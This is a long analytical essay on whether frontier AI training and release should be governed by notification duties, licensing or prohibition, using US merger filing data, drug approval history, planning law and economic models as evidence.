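# Notification versus prohibition in the regulation of frontier AI training and release

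## What notification rules and prohibitions are

A notification rule requires a party to tell a regulator before it acts, and the act stays lawful unless the regulator objects. A prohibition makes a whole class of acts unlawful, without an official weighing each case. Competition law, for example, requires companies in many countries to notify the authorities of a large merger and then wait, but it makes price-fixing agreements between rivals illegal.

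Since about 2023, governments, researchers and AI companies have argued over whether notification rules or prohibitions better suit frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The debate covers both training such a model and releasing it. Months can pass between the two, and in that time the developer learns a great deal about the model that a regulator may never find out.

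### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey by a large international group of experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect, clean and filter data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training needs less computation and more human labour. Developers train the model further on selected material, reward good answers, and test it until it meets their specifications. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, web access and filters against harmful requests. Next, they deploy the system within the company or to customers and the public,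 and then monitor and update it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Laws that target frontier models usually identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Several American rules set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of 2023 workshops on frontier AI regulation, explain that compute is used because it is fairly easy to define and measure and correlates strongly with what a model can do. That correlation may be weakening because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from larger models alone.

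### Four points at which a rule can apply

Before training begins, a regulator can learn only what a company plans or expects. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could report at this point: the start and end dates, the expected compute, a description of the data (for example, whether it includes biological sequences), the expected capability, the location of the computing cluster, the security measures, and the names of the teams that will test the model. Companies already have this information, so reporting it takes little work compared with the training run. Officials can also check the items against one another, because researchers have found regular relationships between compute, data and performance, known as scaling laws. If the figures in a filing do not fit together, an official has a reason to ask questions.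 Companies worry most about confidentiality, since dates and compute reveal costs and release plans to competitors. Belfield proposes publishing some items and giving the more sensitive ones only to governments.

Forecasts can be wrong. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of a longer white paper, warn that new capabilities are not reliably predictable and that intensive testing is often the only way to find them. This is the case for a rule that applies during training, when a developer can test saved intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for American regulation, would have developers predict in advance how the model will perform at several checkpoints. In principle, developers would have an incentive to predict honestly, because overestimating performance would mean paying for safety and security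 measures they do not need, while underestimating it would risk a pause in training or closer scrutiny.

The next point comes before internal use, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Companies use their own models to write code and to help design the next generation, often in versions that lack the usual refusals and have wider access to company systems. Because internal use doesn't produce the public signals that follow a release, such as user complaints, press coverage and outside researchers' tests, a regulator knows only what the company discloses. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing starts.

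The regulator is better informed before public release than at the other three points because it can examine a finished model. By then, however, thieves may have copied the model's weights, which they can do as soon as training ends. *Certified Safe* gives this as a main reason to start control before training. The form of release also matters, because a company can withdraw a model that customers use through its servers but cannot withdraw weights that the public has downloaded.

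### From reporting duty to prohibition

At any of these points a government can choose among four rules, here in order of strictness.

| Rule | If the regulator does nothing | Who must prove what | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | The act goes ahead, and the rule gives no power to stop it | Nobody has to prove that the act is safe; the developer must report accurately | Whatever the form asks for, often after the event |
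| Notification regime with a waiting period | The act may go ahead when the period ends | The developer must file complete information; the regulator must find grounds to object | The plans of everyone above the threshold, before they act |
| Licence requirement | The act stays unlawful | The developer must show that the act meets the standard | The plans, and the evidence for their safety |
| Prohibition | The act stays unlawful | The state must prove a breach; a developer's evidence of safety is irrelevant | Nothing from those who obey; breaches come to light through inspections or informants |

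California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, consists largely of reporting duties. Developers must send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use and report serious incidents within 15 days. Kwon and Casper observe that the state receives these summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify them.

A small change in a law's wording can turn a notification regime into a licence requirement, as happened in American drug law. Under a 1938 statute, manufacturers had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and the application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval instead, with a decision normally due within 180 days. Manufacturers had to supply evidence under both versions, but after 1962 they could no longer sell a new drug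 just because the FDA had not objected.

Thalidomide prompted that change. Its American licensee filed in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey, a new FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the clinical evidence was thin and data on long-term toxicity were missing. Foreign officials later linked the drug to severe birth defects. The older rule did let Kelsey keep the drug off the market, though only because she objected, so Margaret Hamburg, a later FDA commissioner, was too harsh in saying that the 1962 law ended the agency's time as "a helpless bystander". But the duty to file did not cover distributing a drug for trials, and the company had given thalidomide to nearly 20,000 patients without the agency's knowledge. The FDA identified 17 American cases of thalidomide-linked birth defects. A rule on public release similarly does not cover internal use of an AI model.

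*Certified Safe* proposes "approval regulation" for AI, modelled on aircraft certification, with licences required at two main points, before training and before deployment. It argues that the scheme would be manageable because developers all follow roughly the same steps and only a few models would exceed the threshold. Carpenter (2024), a Harvard scholar of the FDA, doubts that a simple version would fit, because the regulated product is hard to define and the harms are too uncertain for anyone to estimate their probability reliably. These objections weigh more heavily against licensing than against notification, because officials need a standard to grant a licence but can learn from a notice without one. Toner and Fist reached a similar view in 2023, recommending a registry of large models as a first step because agencies lacked expertise and no agreed set of safety tests existed. *Domestic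 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lays out a path in which notice before training grows into compulsory risk assessment and eventually prior approval. Proposals to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, are at the strict end of the range.

A rule's official name can mislead. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in 2026 that the Trump administration's "voluntary" framework for frontier models amounts to a de facto licensing regime. A practical way to settle such disputes is to check whether a developer releases its model when it has heard nothing from the government. The rule works as notification if the developer goes ahead, and as a licence requirement if it is afraid to.

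### An everyday example: extending a house

English planning law applies most of these devices to home extensions. The owner of a terraced or semi-detached house may generally build a single-storey extension up to three metres beyond the rear wall without telling the council. Between three and six metres, the owner must notify the council first. Wychavon District Council's *Guidance note larger home extension* gives the corresponding figures for a detached house as four and eight metres. Anything deeper needs full planning permission, which is a licence requirement, and so does an extension in the notification range if the house is in a conservation area.

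Three metres is therefore the filing threshold, the size above which notice is due. Under *The Town and Country Planning (General Permitted Development) (England) Order 2015*, the owner sends the council a description, a plan and the neighbours' addresses. The council writes to the neighbours, who have at least 21 days to object. If one of them does, the council must judge the effect on the adjoining homes and give or refuse approval. It may also refuse if the owner has supplied too little information. If the council sends no decision within the 42-day waiting period, building may begin, even if a neighbour has objected. This rule, clearance by silence, protects the owner against a slow council but leaves the neighbours to bear the consequences of the delay. The owner must still build what the notice described.

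A harmful act can fall below a notification threshold. An extension of 2.9 metres might darken a neighbour's only window, yet nobody has to file it. A call-in power lets the regulator review an act that nobody filed. If the council had this power over small extensions, it would catch the rare harmful one, but every owner who built one would lose some certainty. British ministers hold a call-in power over foreign and domestic investments that may threaten national security.

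### Information and distortion

Two questions decide much of the choice between notification and prohibition: which rule gives the regulator better information, and which distorts behaviour more.

Notification gives a regulator more information than prohibition does, since law-abiding developers describe their plans, and a prohibition gives them no reason to. But a filing is useful only if someone competent reads it in time. The 1938 drug law brought in over 6,000 applications in its first nine years and 13,000 by 1962, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*. Errors depend on regulator capacity, meaning the staff, skill, time and access available for review. An overloaded agency lets harmful acts through (false clearances) if its silence counts as clearance, and holds up harmless ones (false blocks) if a licence is required. A filing's usefulness also depends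 on what it must contain. The 1938 law required proof of safety but not of effectiveness, and after experts reviewed the drugs approved under it, the FDA concluded that about a third did not work.

Distortion is any change in behaviour that a rule causes, other than giving up the harmful act itself. The homeowner who wanted 3.3 metres may settle for three to avoid a fee (£96, according to Rushmoor Borough Council's *Larger home extensions*), a six-week wait and a letter to the neighbours. If many owners do this, the records will show an unusual number of extensions just under the line, which statisticians call bunching. A nervous owner may instead file a 2.8-metre plan to be safe, and such over-filing uses up the council's time. Toner and Fist note that because American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, some people split large sums into smaller ones. They expect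 AI developers to find similarly creative ways of counting compute if much depends on the count. A developer can also keep a model in-house, and *Certified Safe* lists covert internal deployment among the main problems of enforcement. One response, which Ball (2025) and a co-author set out for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is to apply the threshold to the company instead of the model, since a company can shrink one training run more easily than it can shrink itself.

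A prohibition also distorts behavior, because it stops harmless acts in the class it covers and gives those who continue a reason to hide. Which rule does less damage depends on how common harmful acts are and how much harm each kind of error does, so choosing between them takes a worked comparison.

Because AI notification duties are only a few years old, most of the evidence has to come from other fields. Merger and investment filings are the best substitute. American law has required advance notice of large mergers since 1976, so the record covers many changes in thresholds and government. Agencies publish annual totals of filings, investigations and objections. Most individual files stay confidential, but court cases and some decisions are public, so outsiders can check part of what the agencies report.

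AI differs from these fields because a handful of well-resourced companies build frontier models, as Anderljung and colleagues expected, and because the technology changes fast enough to make a threshold or safety test obsolete within a few years. The harm may also be irreversible. Although a court can sometimes break up a bad merger, no authority can recover a dangerous model once copies of its weights have spread.

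## When a filing rule does better than a ban

Whether the state should require notice of a project, wait for its results or forbid it depends largely on who knows more about it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the theory behind this idea. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares safety rules with liability, the duty to pay for harm after causing it. The choice between them depends on four factors: how much private parties know compared with the authorities, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run.

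If private parties know more than the state about a danger, the state does better to intervene after harm occurs. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell 2003) gives the example of an exposed live wire. Officials who do not know how likely someone is to step on it cannot set a sensible fine for leaving it there, but an injury is evidence of the danger. If the person responsible could not pay for the harm, the state does better to intervene before it occurs. If an act brings someone 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, a penalty imposed only after harm must reach 500 to deter, since 10% of 500 equals the 50 gained. Someone who owns less than 500 will go ahead. A penalty of 100 that is sure to follow the act itself deters anyone who owns at least 50. A duty to file also allows a penalty before harm occurs, because a prosecutor can fine a company for not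 filing whether or not harm follows.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) also considers a regulator that knows the range of risks but not the risk that any one party poses. The regulator sets one standard for everyone, and the best such standard suits the average party, so low-risk parties take too much care and high-risk parties too little. A ban is the crudest standard of this kind. It does little harm if nearly all the projects in the class are dangerous, but a great deal if the dangerous ones are rare. A filing rule can give the regulator the missing information about each project if filers tell the truth.

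Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes when the state decides what a law requires from how detailed the law is. The state fixes the content of a rule before people act and the content of a standard afterwards. A rule costs more to write, while a standard costs more to apply in each case. Case-by-case review of filings lies between the two, since the official decides after seeing the plan but before the act. A ban can be detailed, with many exceptions, if the legislature knows enough to draw the lines.

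### A model with illustrative numbers

Take 1,000 projects, which could be mergers, training runs or model releases. The numbers below are illustrative and the units arbitrary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of projects that are harmful | 0.01 |
| H | Harm done by a harmful project | 10,000 |
| B | Benefit of a harmless project | 100 |
| a | Share of harmful projects that nobody files | 0.1 |
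| s | Chance that review catches a harmful filing | 0.8 |
| e | Share of harmless projects that review wrongly blocks | 0.05 |
| c | Cost of filing and delay for a harmless project | 2 |
| v | Share of projects that evade a ban | 0.1 |

The loss is the shortfall from a perfect outcome, in which every harmful project stops and every harmless one goes ahead at once. The expected loss per project under each rule is:

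Notification: qH[a + (1 − a)(1 − s)] + (1 − q)(eB + c)

Ban: qHv + (1 − q)(1 − v)B

Ten of the 1,000 projects are harmful. Under notification, one of the ten goes unfiled. Officials catch 80% of the other nine, or 7.2 on average, and miss 1.8. So 2.8 harmful projects go ahead and cause 28,000 in harm. Each of the 990 harmless projects loses 5 on average through wrongful blocks and 2 through filing and delay, which adds 6,930. The total is 34,930, or about 35 per project.

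Under the ban, only one harmful project goes ahead, causing 10,000 in harm. But the ban also stops 891 harmless projects worth 100 each, a loss of 89,100. The total loss is 99,100, or about 99 per project, nearly three times the loss under notification.

For 1,000 projects, the loss is 2.8H + 6,930 under notification and H + 89,100 under the ban. Notification therefore does better until H reaches about 45,700, some 460 times the benefit of a harmless project, and the ban does better above that.

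In this example, one in ten harmful projects evades either rule, so the ban's only advantage is that it stops the 1.8 harmful projects that developers would file and officials would wrongly clear. Evasion could well be higher under a ban, because developers who file risk only a delay and perhaps a refusal, while those who obey a ban are certain to lose the project. If 28% of projects evaded the ban, as many harmful ones would go ahead as under notification, and the ban would not be the better rule at any value of H.

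### When officials cannot read every filing

Suppose that officials have time to review only one filing in five, picked at random, and that the rest are cleared automatically. They review 1.8 of the nine harmful filings and catch 80% of those, or 1.44. The other 7.56 go ahead along with the unfiled project, making 8.56 in all. Wrongful blocks also fall, from 5% of harmless projects to 1%, so the average loss per harmless project drops from 7 to 3, for a total of 2,970. The loss under notification becomes 8.56H + 2,970. This equals the ban's loss of H + 89,100 when 7.56H = 86,130, so the ban does better once H passes about 11,400, roughly a quarter of the crossing point under full review.

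Under a licence requirement, the four fifths of filings that nobody reads stay blocked instead, and only 1.36 harmful projects go ahead. These are the unfiled one and 0.36 that officials read and wrongly approve. But the requirement also stops 81% of harmless projects. The table shows the loss per project.

| Harm (H) | Notification, all filings reviewed | Notification, one in five reviewed | Licence, one in five reviewed | Ban |
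|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35 | 89 | 96 | 99 |
| 15,000 | 49 | 131 | 103 | 104 |
| 50,000 | 147 | 431 | 150 | 139 |

If the regulator reviews one filing in five, notification is best up to a harm of 11,000, a licence requirement from there to 19,250, and a ban above that. If it reviews every filing, notification and licensing give the same result in this model, because the regulator always responds, so the choice between them matters only to the extent that it leaves filings unreviewed.

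Assuming that officials choose filings to study at random is harsh on the filing rule. According to *Enforcement of Merger Control* (Cosnita-Langlais, 2015), a survey of the theory, the European Commission opened in-depth investigations into about 4% of the mergers notified to it between 1990 and January 2015 and cleared the others after a preliminary look. If a quick first reading puts half of the harmful filings into the fifth that officials study closely, the crossing point rises from 11,400 to about 16,000. Over-filing lowers it again. With only a few frontier developers, the difficulty would be the skill and hours that each filing takes rather than the number of filings, but that would also lower s.

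### Projects that firms drop or change

The calculation so far assumes that firms propose the same 1,000 projects under either rule. In practice, firms anticipate review and never submit some of the worst projects. In the example with full review, abandoning a harmful project prevents an average loss of 2,800, since 28% of such projects would have gone ahead. Abandoning a harmless project loses 100 of benefit but avoids an average of 7 in filing costs and wrongful blocks, for a net loss of 93. Deterrence is therefore a net benefit as long as review leads firms to abandon no more than 30 harmless projects for each harmful one.

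That ratio depends heavily on H. *Deterrence in Merger Review*, a model of recent policy changes at the two American merger agencies, predicts that the changes will deter bad mergers but even more good ones. If a bad project did only three times as much harm as a good one did good, each deterred bad project would save 84, which would not justify losing even one good project. If the harm were 100 times the benefit, the same pattern of deterrence would be worthwhile.

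A reviewer's mistakes also affect what firms propose. Sørgard (2009), in *Optimal Merger Policy*, showed that an authority committed to a given number of investigations may deter good mergers if its decisions are poor, because honest firms expect to be treated badly. In the working-paper version, deterrence does good but the investigations themselves may do harm, because once the worst mergers have been deterred, officials spend their time on cases where they are more likely to block something useful. A regulator's record of blocked projects is thus a bad guide to its value. Barros, Clougherty and Seldeslachts argue that the number of merger proposals is a better sign of a change in policy than how anticompetitive the proposals are.

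Firms also know things about their projects that the regulator does not. *Contested Mergers and Equilibrium Antitrust Policy* (Besanko and Spulber, 1993) examines this problem for an authority that cannot directly see how much a merger would cut costs, when the firms can see this and use it to decide whether to propose the merger. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) summarises the result: if the authority commits in advance to judging mergers by their effect on consumers, this changes which mergers firms file, and society as a whole gains. The approval standard also affects mergers the authority never reviews, because firms compare their private information with it before they file.

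In *Merger Policy with Merger Choice*, Nocke and Whinston (2010) model a target company that could merge with any one of several others, and an authority that sees only the merger the companies propose. Suppose a merger with a large rival would bring the companies 30 and consumers 5, while one with a small rival would bring the companies 20 and consumers 20. If the authority approves any merger that benefits consumers, the companies will propose the large one. If it requires the large merger to bring consumers at least 10, they will propose the small one. Nocke and Whinston prove that the best policy requires a larger gain for consumers the larger the acquirer, and that it may never approve the largest mergers. Case-by-case review can therefore include a ban on one class of mergers, even though some of them would be good, because the ban leads firms to propose better ones.

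A filing threshold sorts projects crudely because it has to use something everyone can measure, usually size. In a model by Gonzalez and Benitez, which Cosnita-Langlais describes, the authority reviews some harmless mergers only because they are large and misses harmful ones because they are small. It can learn more by letting firms choose whether to file. If it investigates unfiled mergers often enough and the fine for wrongly staying silent is high enough, firms with harmful mergers file and firms with harmless ones do not. If the fine is too low, this sorting fails, and it works better to require filing above a size threshold and leave it voluntary below. A regulator that can call in unfiled projects for review therefore learns much less without serious penalties.

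Review can also improve a project, which the sums above leave out. A company may drop the worst part of a merger, or sell a factory, to win approval. This keeps the benefit and removes some of the harm, which a blanket ban cannot do. However, Cosnita-Langlais notes that follow-up studies for the American and European authorities cast doubt on how well such conditions work.

### What a regulator learns, and what it cannot undo

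A regulator that reads many filings learns what a normal one looks like. If that experience raised the chance of catching a harmful filing from 80% to 90%, the loss under notification would fall from 35 to 26 per project, and the level of harm at which a ban becomes the better choice would double to about 91,300. Under a ban, officials have little chance to learn that the ban is too broad or that they have overestimated the danger.

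Some facts come to light only if a project goes ahead. *Ex ante or ex post competition policy?* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2011) shows when an authority does better to wait for them. Suppose a merger has a 70% chance of bringing society 100 a year and a 30% chance of costing it 300 a year. On average it costs 20 a year, so an authority that must make a final decision in advance should block it. Now suppose the authority can allow the merger, watch it for a year and, if it turns out badly, reverse it at a cost of 200. A good merger brings 500 over five years. A bad one costs 300 in its first year and 200 to undo. The expected result is 0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 500, a gain of 200. If reversal cost more than about 870, the expected result would be a loss and the authority should block the merger at the outset.

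The 2023 paper proves the general rule that a regulator should block a project in advance only if it expects the project to do net harm and the cost of undoing it exceeds a certain threshold. The threshold is higher for projects that will last longer or have a wider range of possible results. Great uncertainty is therefore a reason to let a project start, as long as someone can stop it later.

Companies can make a project more expensive to stop. When the European Commission cleared Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, it thought that integrating the two platforms was unlikely to be technically simple. Facebook later integrated them, which Ottaviani and Wickelgren cite as a way to make a break-up more expensive. The Commission also fined Facebook for giving inaccurate information about how hard it would be to match users' accounts, though it said its decision had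 considered the possibility of matching. The filing had failed in its basic purpose of informing officials, who discovered this only after the merger.

The power to reverse mergers may also deter firms from mergers that would on average have benefited society. In the 2011 model, the authority undoes a merger when the firm gains most from it and leaves it alone only when the firm gains little, so the authority may do better by promising not to review mergers again. However, the threat of reversal can make a merged firm behave well, for example by holding its prices down. Tropeano (2020), in *Ex ante or Ex post?*, proposes letting firms choose between review before and after a merger. In that model, the choice always serves consumers better than compulsory review beforehand, and better than compulsory review afterwards unless the merger is likely to be very anticompetitive.

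A regulator that can order an AI company to shut down a model on the company's own servers has some reason to allow the release and monitor it. If the public can download the model's weights, the release can't be reversed, so the regulator has to rely entirely on review beforehand.

### When nobody knows q or H

The example assumed that one project in 100 is harmful. If one in ten were harmful, with everything else unchanged, notification would lose about 286 per project and the ban 181, and the ban would do better once H passed 4,150. If one in 1,000 were harmful, the ban would do better only once H passed about 460,000. The comparison depends almost entirely on the expected harm per project, q multiplied by H. The ban does better when this exceeds about 460 with full review, or about 115 with one filing in five reviewed.

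A small chance of a very large harm can make a ban the better choice. Suppose officials think that a harmful project would probably do 10,000 of damage but see a 5% chance that it would do a million. The expected damage is 59,500, so the ban does better even if every filing is reviewed. Two experts who agree about everything except that 5% could recommend opposite rules, and few past cases could show which expert is right. Carpenter's doubt about estimating the probability of AI's harms applies equally to this calculation. A government can use these calculations to see which beliefs would justify each rule for frontier models, but not to decide which rule to choose.

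Officials who cannot estimate q for every project may still know where it is high. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 projects share a visible feature, and these 50 include five of the ten harmful projects. Banning those 50 and requiring notice of the other 950 gives a total loss of 29,665, compared with 34,930 for notification alone and 99,100 for a complete ban. Kaplow's distinction is useful here because a narrow, detailed ban can work alongside a filing rule. The ban must rest on a feature that officials can check and that developers cannot easily remove. A company that can avoid the ban by relabelling a project, or by training a slightly smaller model, will face only a review.

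## Merger filing in the United States since 1976

American law prohibited harmful mergers for 62 years before it required companies to give notice of them. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". In Kaplow's terms, this is a standard rather than a rule. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*, a study of the kidney dialysis industry, quotes Senator Philip Hart, who complained in 1975, when companies still did not have to notify the government before merging, that officials could learn of pending mergers only by reading the press.

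In a 2020 version of the study, Wollmann describes how rivals took advantage of this by negotiating quietly, telling as few people as possible and combining their operations before officials found out. Once two companies had shared information and mixed their assets, a court could rarely separate them, and judges often declined to undo a merger even when the government proved it was unlawful. The government sued in 1957 over El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of its only potential rival, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado was still ruling on the case in 1972 (*United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Company*). The challenge took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times, according to Stapp's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019).

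The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) kept the Clayton Act's test and added a duty to file before closing. Filing began in 1978, after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had written the detailed rules.

### From filing to lawsuit

The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division both receive every filing and agree which of them will investigate. The duty to file depends mainly on the value of the deal. Congress first set the threshold at $15 million and raised it to $50 million from February 2001. Since 2005 it has risen with national output, and it reached $126.4 million in February 2025, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. A higher threshold can apply if the target's assets are mainly patents, trademarks and trade secrets. In 2022 it was $404 million, compared with an ordinary threshold of $101 million.

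In most reportable deals both the buyer and the seller file, describing the transaction, the industry and their own businesses. The fee runs from $30,000 for the smallest deals to $2.39 million for the largest. The companies must then wait 30 days, or 15 if the deal is a cash offer to a company's shareholders or a sale out of bankruptcy. Officials can end the wait early, let it run out, or issue a "second request" for more information and documents, which extends the wait until both companies have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed.

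Under the act, companies may merge if neither agency acts by the deadline, but either agency can still challenge a completed merger, including one that was too small to require filing. To stop a deal, an agency has to sue and persuade a judge. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' $945 million purchase of JenaValve, which would have combined the only two companies running clinical trials of a device for a dangerous heart valve condition. A federal court issued a preliminary injunction, and the companies abandoned the deal. In another 2025 case, involving makers of medical device coatings, the FTC lost in court, but its complaint had already led the buyer to sell part of its business.

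Companies that do not file, or that close before the waiting period ends, face a penalty of up to $53,088 a day, or about $19 million a year. In January 2025 the FTC sued three oil companies because the buyers had taken over much of the target's daily business before closing. The companies agreed to pay $5.6 million. The Justice Department has accused the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents in some filings and of not making others. The maximum penalty is over $650 million, and the case is still in court. The agencies generally seek no penalty from a first-time offender who overlooked the requirement to file, files promptly and explains the lapse. In fiscal year 2025 they received 31 late filings of this kind and brought three penalty cases.

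### What the agencies did with the filings

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, companies reported 2,006 transactions worth $2.5 trillion. The agencies had the power to issue a second request in 1,944 of them. They opened an initial investigation into 189 of those (9.7%) and issued second requests in 41 (2.1%).

The agencies took enforcement action against 18 mergers. Five went to litigation and five ended in settlements filed for public comment or court approval. The parties abandoned four before any lawsuit and restructured another four after officials raised concerns. The FTC counted 32 actions in the previous year, when the number of filings was similar. Outsiders can see little of what happened in the remaining investigations, since the agencies publicise relatively few outcomes of second requests, according to Akin (2026), a law firm that tracks merger reviews.

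Only two of the 18 actions in 2025 concerned mergers that the companies had not reported. Unreported deals are far more numerous than reported ones, and the agencies have the same legal power over both, but officials can act only on the unreported deals they find through the trade press or through tips from customers and competitors.

The annual report gives the agencies' spending but not their staff numbers. In 2025 the FTC spent $218 million on antitrust and the Antitrust Division spent $244 million. Both sums include spending on non-merger cases. Filing fees brought in $564 million, more than the two sums combined. Without a 2022 law that raised fees on the biggest deals, the agencies would have collected about $310 million.

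The recent figures include a test of regulator capacity, because the number of filings more than doubled between 2020 and 2021.

| Fiscal year | Transactions reported | Second requests | Share receiving one | Requests for early clearance granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,832 | 54 | 3.0% | 1,102 of 1,374 |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 861 of 1,133 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 417 of 2,124 |
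| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 5 of 1,345 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | 0 of 780 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 3 of 858 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 265 of 911 |

In 2022 the agencies received nearly twice as many filings as in 2020 and issued one fewer second request. The additional mergers may have been mostly harmless, or the agencies may be able to run only about 40 to 60 full investigations a year, in which case the surge let more harmful mergers through. The totals fit either explanation. Harmless deals also took longer, because the agencies almost stopped ending the waiting period early and did not resume on any scale until 2025.

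### What happened when the threshold rose

Congress exempted small mergers from reporting because it believed they could do little harm, but the agencies' investigations give some reason to doubt this. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2024) reports that in 2020 the agencies investigated 169 of the 1,637 reported mergers, about 10%, and 8.4% of those within $50 million above the filing threshold. If deals just above the threshold raise concerns almost as often as the average deal, some just below it probably do too.

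The increase in the filing threshold from $15 million to $50 million in 2001 made it possible to study the question. Notifications fell by about 70%. According to ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, second requests halved between 2000 and 2002. But a merger boom ended in the same years, so the raw totals don't show how much of the decline was due to the change in the law.

To isolate the effect of the 2001 change in filing requirements, *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared mergers of a size that required filing only before 2001 with mergers large enough to require it throughout. It also compared horizontal mergers, which are between companies in the same industry, with all others. A boom or slump should affect all these groups similarly, but a loss of antitrust scrutiny should matter most to small horizontal mergers.

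Investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and horizontal mergers in that group rose sharply relative to the others. Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, estimates the increase at 324 horizontal mergers a year, involving target companies with about $53 billion of revenue over ten years. The estimate barely changes if the sample excludes either deals above $150 million or software companies, which accounted for about 10% of the newly exempt horizontal mergers.

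For comparison, the agencies blocked an average of 13 mergers a year, of any size, before the change and nine a year after it. These estimates imply that the old threshold had discouraged about 25 mergers between competitors for each merger the agencies blocked. This supports Sørgard's warning about judging a regulator by what it blocks, but the estimates do not show whether the 324 mergers were harmful.

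That gap is the main objection in Stapp's review of the study. Wollmann had to treat companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit government industry code, and these codes are much broader than the markets that antitrust officials use. For example, dialysis clinics in Ohio and Oregon share a code but do not compete for patients. Stapp cites a comparison with 80 criminal price-fixing indictments from the 1970s. In 52 of them, the industry code was at least 100 times as large as the affected market. Some of the additional mergers may therefore have involved companies that never competed. Others may have been beneficial deals that companies had avoided for fear of a mistaken challenge. Wollmann accepts that the study cannot show which policy is better, because the exemption also saved companies money and freed officials for other cases.

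One innocent explanation, that companies were simply avoiding the fee and the 30-day wait, fits the data badly. Mergers between companies in different industries should then have risen as well, because they could avoid the same fee and wait. Fear of a mistaken challenge is harder to rule out, since it too would affect competitors most.

The change also reduced what the public could learn about mergers. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (Wollmann, 2023) examined 123,000 mergers and found that the parties had not disclosed the price in about 60% of them. Lawyers advise clients that publicity can alert the authorities to an exempt deal. After 2001, the number of mergers with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50% relative to those with published ones. Accounting rules make it possible to recover some of the missing prices, because a listed company must report its total cash spending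 on acquisitions. If it spent $60 million on two companies in a year and announced a price of $25 million for one, the other cost $35 million. Most of the recovered prices were between $10 million and $100 million, so the original law would have required filings for most of these deals. Earlier studies, which left out deals without a published price, had missed more than half of the output affected by exempt horizontal mergers.

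### Whether the exempt mergers did harm

Dialysis clinics are a better place than the whole economy to look for harm from unreported mergers. Patients need several treatments a week and go to a clinic near home, so a researcher can identify the competitors in each area. A clinic is worth about $4 million, so a chain can buy a dozen rivals without filing. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, sets most prices, so clinics compete for patients on quality of care.

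Wollmann followed about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report about half of them. When a reportable purchase would have left an area with very little competition, the FTC made the companies sell the clinic in close to 90% of cases. It almost never did so when the purchase was exempt, even if the purchase created a local monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition, patients' survival rate fell from 86% to 84%, and the share who went to hospital rose from 64% to 68%. Quality had been stable before these purchases. Reportable purchases had no such effect, presumably because the FTC had stopped the harmful ones.

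The study then uses a model of how patients choose clinics and how clinics choose quality to estimate the effect of making every purchase reportable. The estimated benefit, mostly from longer lives, is about $2.1 billion, while the agency's additional work would have cost $10 million. That cost is low partly because the model predicts that companies would not have attempted most of the harmful purchases. The calculation leaves out companies' filing costs, but with roughly 2,000 exempt purchases, those would have had to exceed $1 million per clinic, a quarter of a clinic's value, to cancel the benefit.

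This is strong evidence that filing matters in dialysis, and it answers the complaint about industry codes. It is less clear whether the same is true elsewhere. Opening a dialysis clinic is slow and expensive, so a local monopoly lasts. An unreported merger would do less damage in an industry that newcomers can enter easily. Wollmann still expects the benefits of filing to exceed the costs in many other industries. Washington, California and Colorado now have reporting requirements for mergers in all industries, and Australia made notification compulsory in 2026.

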